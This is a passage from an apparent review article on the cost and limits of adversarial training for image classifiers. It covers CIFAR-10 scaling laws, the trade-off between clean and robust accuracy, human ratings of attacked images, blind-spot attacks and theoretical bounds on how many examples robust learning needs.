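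In *Double Visual Defense*, the large run that followed AdvXL, Wang and colleagues instead trained a complete CLIP model adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B, without ImageNet's labelled training images. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can handle classes for which it was given no labelled examples. The recipe again increases the compute per image in stages, from 112-pixel images with two attack steps to 224 pixels with three and then 336 pixels with four.

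The result, called ΔCLIP, has 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The 336-pixel version of OpenAI's original CLIP has 76.6% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Before ΔCLIP, researchers had mostly given the original model a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, because adversarial training from the start looked too expensive. The best of those models in the comparison has 42.5% robust accuracy, even though it trained on ImageNet images and ΔCLIP did not. ΔCLIP is also larger and trained on more data, so adversarial training from the start doesn't account for the whole difference.

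An experiment with LLaVA, a language model that uses a CLIP encoder to answer questions about pictures, gives more direct support for starting early. Wang and colleagues tried to train LLaVA adversarially with two encoders. The extra training made the model more robust with ΔCLIP, but with the original CLIP the training collapsed and left the model unusable.

Other groups have found similar benefits. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models with image encoders from AdvXL generally withstand attacks better than those with CLIP encoders that had only a short round of adversarial training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less compute than training from scratch. It keeps the trained CLIP model but does the adversarial fine-tuning on captioned web images, like those CLIP originally learned from, instead of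 a dataset with labelled classes.

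## The case that robustness stays too expensive

Sceptics can accept all of these savings and still doubt that scale will deliver reliable robustness, because of the compute needed for each further point of robust accuracy. Researchers have measured this most closely on CIFAR-10, where each tenfold increase in compute seems to add less than the one before, and the best networks still perform well below people. Robust networks also misclassify more ordinary images than other networks do, so anyone who deploys one accepts a higher error rate even when no one is attacking it.

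### The CIFAR-10 scaling experiments

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Language model developers use these laws to plan large runs from the results of small ones. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for adversarial training to 238 runs on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too few for such a study, so they made new ones with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million of these images and, with rare exceptions, used each image only once. The laws therefore measure the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

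Bartoldson and colleagues measured the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. They produced seven datasets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65 by varying the generator and its number of steps.

All the runs used a ten-step attack, so each adversarial update took about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with about three for an ordinary update.

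### The loss formula

Their main formula splits the test loss into three terms:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The loss L combines the network's performance on clean and attacked images.

The first term is the loss from the network being too small. Its fitted values are A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so ten times as many weights shrink it by about 42%. The second term is the loss from having too few images. Its exponent β is 0.23, so ten times as many images shrink it by about 41%. E′ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become.

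Image quality enters through B′ and E′:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Poor images raise the floor, E′. They also make B′ smaller, which only means that adding more of them removes less of the loss.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these laws to help plan the largest run, in which they trained a WideResNet with 366 million weights on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the predicted loss is 0.70, of which the network-size term contributes about 0.06, the data term 0.08 and the floor 0.56. The floor, about four fifths of the total, would remain at any scale.

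To convert loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For the largest run this gives 73.7%, and the measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, and the run also mixed in some real CIFAR-10 images.

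The formula's predictions on new data are better evidence for it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on their best images and the two quality exponents to three other datasets. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss on two datasets they had left out. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they also tried a more complicated formula, in which poor image quality limits how much extra data can help, and this fitted all seven datasets.

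### Dividing a larger budget

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations in total, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The factor is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because the attack steps add computation.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. Under the best split, the number of weights grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the number of images as compute to the power 0.52, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.0 times the weights and 3.3 times the images. When the images are poor, more of the budget should go into the network. On the worst dataset, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for weights and 0.27 for images.

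Bartoldson and colleagues used this advice to beat a 2023 WideResNet that had 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy. By their laws, that network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, they trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the compute to run. Their largest network reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

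That last run took more than 10²¹ operations, the same order of magnitude as the largest AdvXL run on ImageNet, even though the ImageNet images had 49 times as many pixel values.

The same formula implies that more compute would add little. Ten times the compute of the largest run, divided optimally, would shrink the first two terms by about 24% and leave the floor unchanged, raising robust accuracy by about 2.4 points. Another tenfold increase would add 1.8 points.

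### The ceiling near 90%

With an unlimited network and unlimited images, the loss would fall to its floor. If the images were also perfect, with an FID of zero, that floor would be 0.48 and robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues report. With the best generated images they had, the same constants give a ceiling of only about 84%.

They estimate that people would score about 90% on the same benchmark. To reach that level, a WideResNet would need about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the compute of their largest run, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. By their calculation, 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024 would take about 3,000 years to do this.

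The estimate is useful as a warning but not as a measurement. The runs behind the main formula used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimate extends the curve to about four billion times as many. A small error in an exponent would therefore change the estimate enormously.

The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their runs in three ways and describe the results as similar. Two of the formulas include a floor. The third is a plain power law with no floor, drawn through the best runs at each level of compute. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and one of the better image sets, the two formulas with a floor predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of about 80% and 79% on the conversion line. The power law predicts a loss of 0.50, which corresponds to about 88%. The existing runs are too small to show which is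 right. The two formulas with a floor also disagree slightly about the ceiling for perfect images, which the more complicated one puts at about 87%.

The claim that gains will be slow is therefore on firmer ground than the claim that they will stop at 90%.

### The record since 2024

Progress since then has been slow, as the scaling laws predicted. RobustBench still lists the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first.

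The 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy that Bunzel counted as the highest score belongs to a modified version of the same network. The modification, MeanSparse, is an operation added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. MeanSparse did worse on another network, where it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack cut accuracy to 68.94%.

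*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that nobody seems to have lowered. Its vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, though the result isn't on the leaderboard. The model is an ordinary ViT with standard adversarial training and no added defence, so there is less reason to expect an adapted attack to lower the figure.

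Wu and colleagues reached their result partly through very long training. Their large ViT had 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, so five times the training added 2.8 points. For their smaller ViT, three times the training added 1.2 points.

The best figure has therefore risen by about 1.3 points since 2024, with a different type of network. That fits the forecast of slow growth but hardly tests the ceiling, because 75% is still far below it. Nobody appears to have published a CIFAR-10 run with, say, a thousand times more compute.

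### Images that no longer match their labels

The ceiling could reflect a flaw in the formula or in the benchmark. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the images their best network got wrong. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it gets wrong even without an attack.

Three members of the research team sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same with the clean originals. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

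All three people did much worse on the attacked images. They got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. Under that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. In one example, a horse now looks like a dog.

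A benchmark that still counts "horse" as the correct label for such a picture penalises a network for giving the answer people would give. This problem may also affect training. In a preliminary check, the weaker ten-step attack used for training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, and a network trained on that picture is trained to label it a horse.

Invalid images help explain why 100% may be out of reach, but not why networks trail people. On all images, the best network scores 73.71% and the human estimate is 90.46%, a gap of 16.8 points. With the invalid images removed, the scores rise to 79.49% and 96.46%, and the gap is 17.0 points.

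The study has serious limits. It used only three raters, all members of the team who knew what the experiment was about. They judged only images that the network had failed on, so the estimate of 90.46% for the whole test set relies on the unchecked assumption that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. If people misclassify some of them, the estimate is too high. It would also be too high for images designed to fool people, because these attacks targeted the network.

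The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is weak evidence for either, though Bartoldson and colleagues treat it as support for both. The two numbers could have matched by chance, because the ceiling applies to a hypothetical network trained on perfect images, while the human estimate comes from attacks on one particular network. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that attacks designed against a robust network fool people more easily, so attacks on a still more robust one might produce more invalid images and a lower human score.

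### What people see in images made with robust networks

Reznik and colleagues later used many more participants to study a related question, whether robust networks divide the world into categories as people do. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers.

The study took two networks at a time and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network confidently assigned the resulting image to its own target class. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each chose between the two classes for a share of the images, so that every image had ten human judgements.

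People largely agreed with each other. The majority vote of the other viewers predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The four networks predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

That result is less damning than it sounds. The two networks gave opposite answers on each image, so exactly one of them matched any given person, and the four scores had to average 50%. A network whose categories resembled human ones could still have scored far above 50%, but none did.

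A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often than the others did.

The experiment used generated images rather than slightly altered photographs, so it provides no direct evidence about the 90% ceiling. But it weakens the hope that putting more resources into robust accuracy will eventually produce human-like vision. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of the training images, and two networks can satisfy that constraint yet disagree on other images.

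### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

Compute is only part of the price. A network's errors under attack split exactly into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to alter its answer.

Zhang and colleagues built a widely used training loss, TRADES, on this split in 2019. It adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean and attacked images. A larger β gives more weight to keeping predictions stable under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with β = 5 in all their runs.

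Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose a faint texture identifies the class of an image 98% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it within the budget. The overall shape identifies the class only 90% of the time, but the attacker can't change it. A network that relies on the texture has 98% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on the shape has 90% of each. To exceed 90% on clean images, a network has to follow the texture in some cases where it disagrees with the shape, and an attacker can exploit those cases.

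The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may be weaker on real images. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on their smaller ViT, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%. The higher setting reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness, so at least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from poor settings.

Other researchers have tried changing the training procedure. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe the loss of clean accuracy as one of two problems that have held adversarial training back in practice. They train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, keep a running average of the two sets of weights, and periodically restart both copies from that average. Others have used weaker attacks in training, on the theory that excessively strong ones cause the loss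 of clean accuracy.

### How large the loss is in practice

Papers on robustness usually report the robust network's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel supplied the missing figure for all 186 networks in four RobustBench rankings. The table compares the ten most robust networks in each ranking with ordinary networks trained without extra data. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

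| Ranking | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Median ordinary network | Gap to the median | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 93.65% | 98.70% | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 93.80% | 98.70% | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 74.87% | 90.00% | 15.1 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 77.94% | 82.50% | 4.6 points | 13.1 points |

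A five-point drop in accuracy is a much larger relative increase in errors on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the median ordinary network misclassifies 13 images in every thousand and the robust networks about 64, nearly five times as many. On ImageNet, the error rate rises by only about a quarter.

Some of the difference arises because ordinary networks near the top of the rankings often use newer designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old and weak robust networks, and about half of the 184 comparisons use a related design because no figure for the exact one was available.

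The loss of clean accuracy looks smaller outside the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues' ViT is 2.9 points below the median ordinary network on CIFAR-10. AdvXL's largest model, with 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, is above the median, though it needed more than a billion training images. Scale seems to reduce the loss, so a developer can avoid part of it by using more compute.

By a rough calculation, a median ordinary network that fails on every attacked image would still make fewer mistakes than the 73.71% network unless more than about 6% of inputs were attacks. The threshold is about the same for the leading ImageNet network on RobustBench. Attacks probably make up a far smaller share of most systems' inputs. For those systems, adversarial training makes sense only if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error, as it might in a system that screens for prohibited material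 or controls access to a building.

### A comparison from language classifiers

Evidence from language models suggests the opposite about compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examines how much adversarial training a text classifier needs as it gets larger. It reanalyses public data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. Canale published the analysis plan before looking at the results.

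The main task was to recognise spam. The eight classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose text that makes the classifier fail. For each classifier, Canale measured the total compute, including the search for attacks, needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping clean accuracy within two points of where it started.

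All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew as the number of weights to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much compute for its defence. Its original training took ten times as much, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text. The defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

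The experimental design may exaggerate this advantage. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest classifier for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for small classifiers. This probably raised the training compute measured for small classifiers and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes did share a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the differences in training biased the result.

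The target also assumes a fixed attacker who uses the same kind of attack as in training. By Canale's account, Howe and colleagues found that attackers gain more from extra compute than adversarial training does. When the classifiers trained against a weaker attack that picks tokens at random, none reached the target, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time.

The figures aren't directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the text classifiers had already gone through a vast amount of ordinary training and the defence was a short addition, whereas the WideResNets were trained adversarially from beginning to end. The best WideResNet still fails on 26% of attacked images, while every text classifier got its failure rate below 10%. Canale's result suggests that modest protection against a known attack can stay within a practical compute budget as models grow, but it doesn't show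 the same for the last few percentage points of robustness.

### How far the scaling laws reach

Every run behind the CIFAR-10 forecast trained a WideResNet on images 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues say that others should test the scaling laws on different data and networks, such as vision transformers on ImageNet.

The ImageNet results look more hopeful. AdvXL gained about 2.5 points for each doubling of compute with no sign of saturation, whereas the CIFAR-10 formula gives about the same gain for a tenfold increase. Wu and Huang (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack by using larger models and generated images. If they used the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, this replaces AdvXL's 71.0% as the highest published figure. During training, the loss oscillated and the networks overfitted until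 Wu and Huang adjusted the procedure.

ImageNet may be at an earlier point on a similar curve. AdvXL's average covers a range that began at 52.5%, where gains come more easily, and some of the improvement came from more varied images. Nobody seems to have fitted a full set of scaling laws to ImageNet, so the point where gains there would slow is unknown.

Optimists also reply that better methods will change the curve, but how much this helps depends on which part of the formula changes. If a one-step attack could replace the ten-step attack with no loss of robustness, an update would take as much compute as about 9 forward passes instead of 27. By the formula, using that threefold saving for a larger run would add about 1.2 points at the scale of the 73.71% network. That gain is useful, but the same saving would only reduce an estimate of 10³⁰ operations to about 3 × 10²⁹.

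Better training images would help more. The formula predicts that with perfect images, that network would have reached a robust accuracy of about 78%, a gain of more than four points with no additional compute. Gaining as much with the existing images would take a hundred times the compute. Robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning, so better image generators could matter more than faster attacks.

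A different type of network could change the exponents or the floor. The results of Wu and colleagues are the best sign of this so far. With equally long training, their smaller ViT slightly beat a WideResNet with three times as many weights, by 71.31% to 70.69%, and used little more than half the compute per image. They didn't fit a scaling law, so it is unclear whether ViTs improve faster with scale or just start slightly ahead.

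## The case that protection ends close to the training data

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it can be high even if training did almost nothing to protect one group of them. Some researchers think such a group always exists when the data are complex.

### The argument

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, gave the argument its best-known form. (They are a different group from the one that built the TRADES loss.) It runs as follows:

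1. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss around the training images. Even a perfect solution would guarantee robustness around those images and no others.
2. A new image is therefore protected only if there are training images near it.
3. Handwritten digits vary in few ways, so a training set can cover most of them. Photographs vary in so many ways that any practical training set leaves large gaps.
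4. Some valid images fall into the gaps. These are blind spots: ordinary generalisation reaches them, but robustness doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't scale to complex datasets, which they see as the reason for its limited success on ImageNet at the time.

The guarantee stops at the training images, which few would dispute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly states that classical learning theory guarantees that the average training objective carries over to new data, but not that the robustness requirement does. The claim about gaps between training examples follows from geometry, because halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 4 times as many examples if the data vary in two independent ways, but about a million times as many if they vary in twenty.

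The weak point of this argument is that it infers a lack of protection from the lack of a guarantee. Ordinary training gives no guarantee away from the training images either, yet networks usually classify new images correctly. Experiments are needed to determine whether robustness also carries over to new images.

### Distance from the training images

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether attacks succeed more often on test images that are far from the training set. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works poorly, so they compared the numbers that a late layer of a network computes from each picture. If h(x) is that list of numbers for a test image x, and x₁ to x_k are the k training images whose lists are closest to it, the distance is

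D(x) = (1/k) · [ ‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x_k)‖ ],

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length. They used k = 5.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on networks trained with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (similar images of clothing). They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network err. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the change stayed within the training budget.

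On all three datasets, and on a set of German traffic signs, the attacks' success rate tended to rise with distance from the training data. The pattern was similar whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 it held with k as high as 1,000. The trend is shown in charts without a correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge.

They also compared whole datasets. The Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence in the table measures how much the distribution of the test images differs from that of the training images. It is zero when the two match.

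| Dataset | Budget (0–1 scale) | Clean accuracy | Attack success | K-L divergence | Average distance, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 0.046 | 0.42 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.03) | 87.0% | 37.9% | 0.571 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the success rates follow the divergence and not the clean accuracy, but three datasets are thin evidence. The attacker's budget on Fashion-MNIST was also a third of its budget on MNIST, which may be why it succeeded less often there, and the average distance ranks those two datasets in the opposite order. CIFAR-10 clearly differs from both, but in many respects besides coverage. Its success rate is probably also too low, because it implies a robust accuracy of about 54%, compared with 44% to 47% under other attacks on CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group.

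The trend within each dataset is better evidence, though it doesn't establish the cause. Images far from all the training images are often odd, with the object cut off or seen from a strange angle. They may lie near the network's decision boundary because they are hard to classify, and more training images nearby might not help.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, covers several studies that link adversarial examples to regions where training data are sparse. One study describes an attack that starts from images in those regions and still succeeds after adversarial training. But unusual images aren't always more vulnerable. In an experiment in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), adding a white background to CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 40.3% and hardly affected the predictions on clean images.

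### The blind-spot attack

The second experiment looked for blind spots on purpose. Zhang and colleagues took each test image and changed its contrast and brightness slightly:

x′ = αx + β.

Here the pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, α is a little below 1, and β is zero or slightly positive. The new image x′ is a slightly duller digit that anyone can read and the network still classifies correctly, so it is not an adversarial example. The attack then starts from x′, and the budget limits only the change from x′.

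With α = 0.9 and β = 0, the MNIST network's accuracy was 98.3%, about the same as on the original digits. Attack success rose from 9.7% to 75.2%.

Multiplying by 0.9 reduces the difference between black and white by a tenth, while the attacker keeps the full budget of 0.3, so the attack becomes stronger relative to what distinguishes the digits. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the count with the budget also multiplied by α, which makes it 0.27, and the attack's success rate fell to 15.2%. Most of the increase in this case came from the larger relative budget.

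The protection fails once β is positive. Setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 changes the previous case only by making every pixel brighter by 0.05. The contrast is the same and the scaled budget is still 0.27, but the attack succeeded on 82.5% of the images. Clean accuracy was 98.5%.

### Why a grey background breaks the digit network

The likely reason is that the network's first layer had learned to filter out small changes to dark pixels. Mądry and colleagues had inspected the same MNIST network and found that only 3 of the layer's 32 filters had any effect, and that each of them set every pixel below some threshold to zero. MNIST backgrounds are black, so if the threshold is above 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't make a background pixel bright enough to pass through.

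If this explains the blind spots, attack success should depend on how bright the attacker can make the background. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the background of a transformed image has brightness 0.5 × (1 − α) + β, and the attacker can raise it by up to the budget. The table lists some of the measurements in order of the maximum brightness the attacker can reach.

| α | β | Background | Budget | Brightest possible background | Attack success |
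|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |

Across all 13 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried on this network, the attack's success rate never falls as the brightest possible background rises. It climbs steeply just above 0.3, as it would if there were a threshold slightly above the training budget. Results on Fashion-MNIST follow nearly the same order around that dataset's training budget of 0.1.

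The second-to-last column is also the total change to a background pixel, counted from the original digit. By that measure, the attacker has exceeded the budget that the network trained for. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack goes beyond the training threat model, but argue that a digit on a dark grey background is a valid image in its own right and deserves the same protection as one on black. That seems fair for most uses, because people who buy a robust digit reader wouldn't expect its robustness to depend on a perfectly black background.

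The attack therefore shows that protection can depend on details of the training images that people would hardly notice, and that clean accuracy does not reveal when that protection is lost. It is much weaker evidence about gaps in high-dimensional data, because MNIST is the simple case that the argument treats as well covered. The failure also involves only background brightness, which training could vary by including slightly brighter and darker copies of the images. Zhang and colleagues agree that such copies may remove some blind spots, but object that nobody can list every possible variation.

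Zhang and colleagues' own distance measure also fails to identify these blind spots. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of the digits at the full budget, yet the transformed images were hardly farther from the training set than the originals. They take this to mean that blind spots are hard to detect. It could equally mean that feature distance doesn't determine whether an image is protected.

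Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in certified defences as in PGD training. Certified defences train a network so that its robustness can be proved around particular images, but a proof for an image on a black background doesn't cover a copy on a grey one. On MNIST, with α = 0.9, β = 0.05 and a scaled budget, attack success against one such network rose from 2.15% to 80.7%.

Zhang and colleagues made no transformed images for CIFAR-10. They argued instead that about half of the test images are already in blind spots, because attacks on them succeed. This is circular, since the blind spots were supposed to explain why attacks succeed.

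### Changing the data and training again

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered the training and test images in the same way, trained a new network for each alteration, and found that robustness changed sharply. Because each network had trained on images altered like the test images, unfamiliarity with the alteration can't explain the result.

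Two artificial problems show how this can happen. In both, the inputs are spread evenly over all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. The class depends on whether the first number is above one half in one problem, and on whether the sum of all the numbers is above d/2 in the other. A simple rule solves either problem perfectly. An attacker who can change each number by up to ε can fool the first rule only when the first number is within ε of one half, which happens for a share 2ε of the inputs. The same attacker can fool the second rule on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), because many small changes add up. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the input size and attack budget used for CIFAR-10, the shares are about 6% and at least 92%.

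For real images, Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with different levels of saturation, which pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. On the original images, ordinary training reached 95.0% clean accuracy and adversarial training reached 43.2% robust accuracy. Moderate saturation raised robust accuracy to 64.0%, while ordinary training still reached 93.8% clean accuracy. Stronger saturation raised robust accuracy to 79.4%, and ordinary training reached 92.9%. When they pulled the pixel values towards the middle instead, robust accuracy fell to 33.0%, though ordinary training reached 93.8%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits had a similar effect, lowering robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% while the clean accuracy of ordinary training hardly changed.

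They ruled out two possible causes. One was that saturated images leave the attacker less room, because a pixel value already at 1 can't go higher, but letting the attack leave the valid range made almost no difference. The other was that saturation moves the classes farther apart, but versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness.

These results support the claim that robustness is more fragile than accuracy, but they count against explaining that fragility by coverage alone. Every version of CIFAR-10 has the same number of input values per image (3,072), 50,000 training images and ten classes, yet robust accuracy ranges from 33% to almost 80%. Ding and colleagues warn that a training method that does well on one benchmark may do noticeably worse on photographs of the same things taken with different exposure.

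### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. Their proof concerns an artificial problem with two classes. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example is

x = yθ + σ · noise.

θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each of size about 1, that marks the centre of one class. The noise is an independent standard normal number for each input. The noise level σ is a small constant c times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions a single input reveals almost nothing about the class, but all of them together reveal it clearly.

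One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification with a linear classifier whose weights are w = yx. On a new example x′ from the positive class, the score w·x′ contains a signal of about d. The main noise term is about σ²√d = c²d, which is smaller than the signal when c is small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability.

Now let an attacker change every input by up to ε. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the loss is roughly εσd. For a fixed ε and a large d, that exceeds the signal d, and the classifier fails. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the attacker's gain to about εσd/√n. The signal wins again once n is larger than about ε²σ², which means

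n ≈ constant × ε²√d.

This calculation concerns one simple classifier, but the result also includes a matching lower bound on the number of examples that any learning method needs. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no method, regardless of its network or how much computation it uses, has an expected robust accuracy noticeably above the 50% that a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

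The theorem assumes an ℓ∞ attack and noise that grows with dimension as described. If ε is below about a quarter of d^(−1/4), one example is still enough. The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of θ, which the proof draws at random. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy, and that a network design can build in useful knowledge, as convolutional filters do. The budget ε is relative to a class signal of about 1 per input, so the usual 8/255 can't be put directly into the formula.

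The number of examples needed also grows slowly, with the square root of the dimension. Under these conditions, ImageNet, with 49 times as many input dimensions as CIFAR-10, would need only about 7 times as many training examples. It has 26 times as many, though it has 100 times as many classes.

Schmidt and colleagues then changed the problem so that every input is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each input to the nearer of the two values needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding such a thresholding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. The blind-spot attack thus seems to exploit the same thresholding that makes robustness easy to learn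 on MNIST. Thresholding may not be unique to digits, since *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) reports thresholding filters in the early layers of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks more generally.

High dimension alone is therefore not enough to make robust learning hard. A small experiment in *Concave Certificates* (2026) is consistent with this. With 1,000 MNIST training images, the difference between training and test accuracy was larger for 196-pixel images than for 3,136-pixel images. However, resizing a digit doesn't change the number of ways in which digits vary, and the argument of Zhang and colleagues depends on that number.

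### Robust overfitting

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap as robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. The gap measures how much of the protection is lost on new images. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that withstood PGD on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images, a gap of about 50 points.

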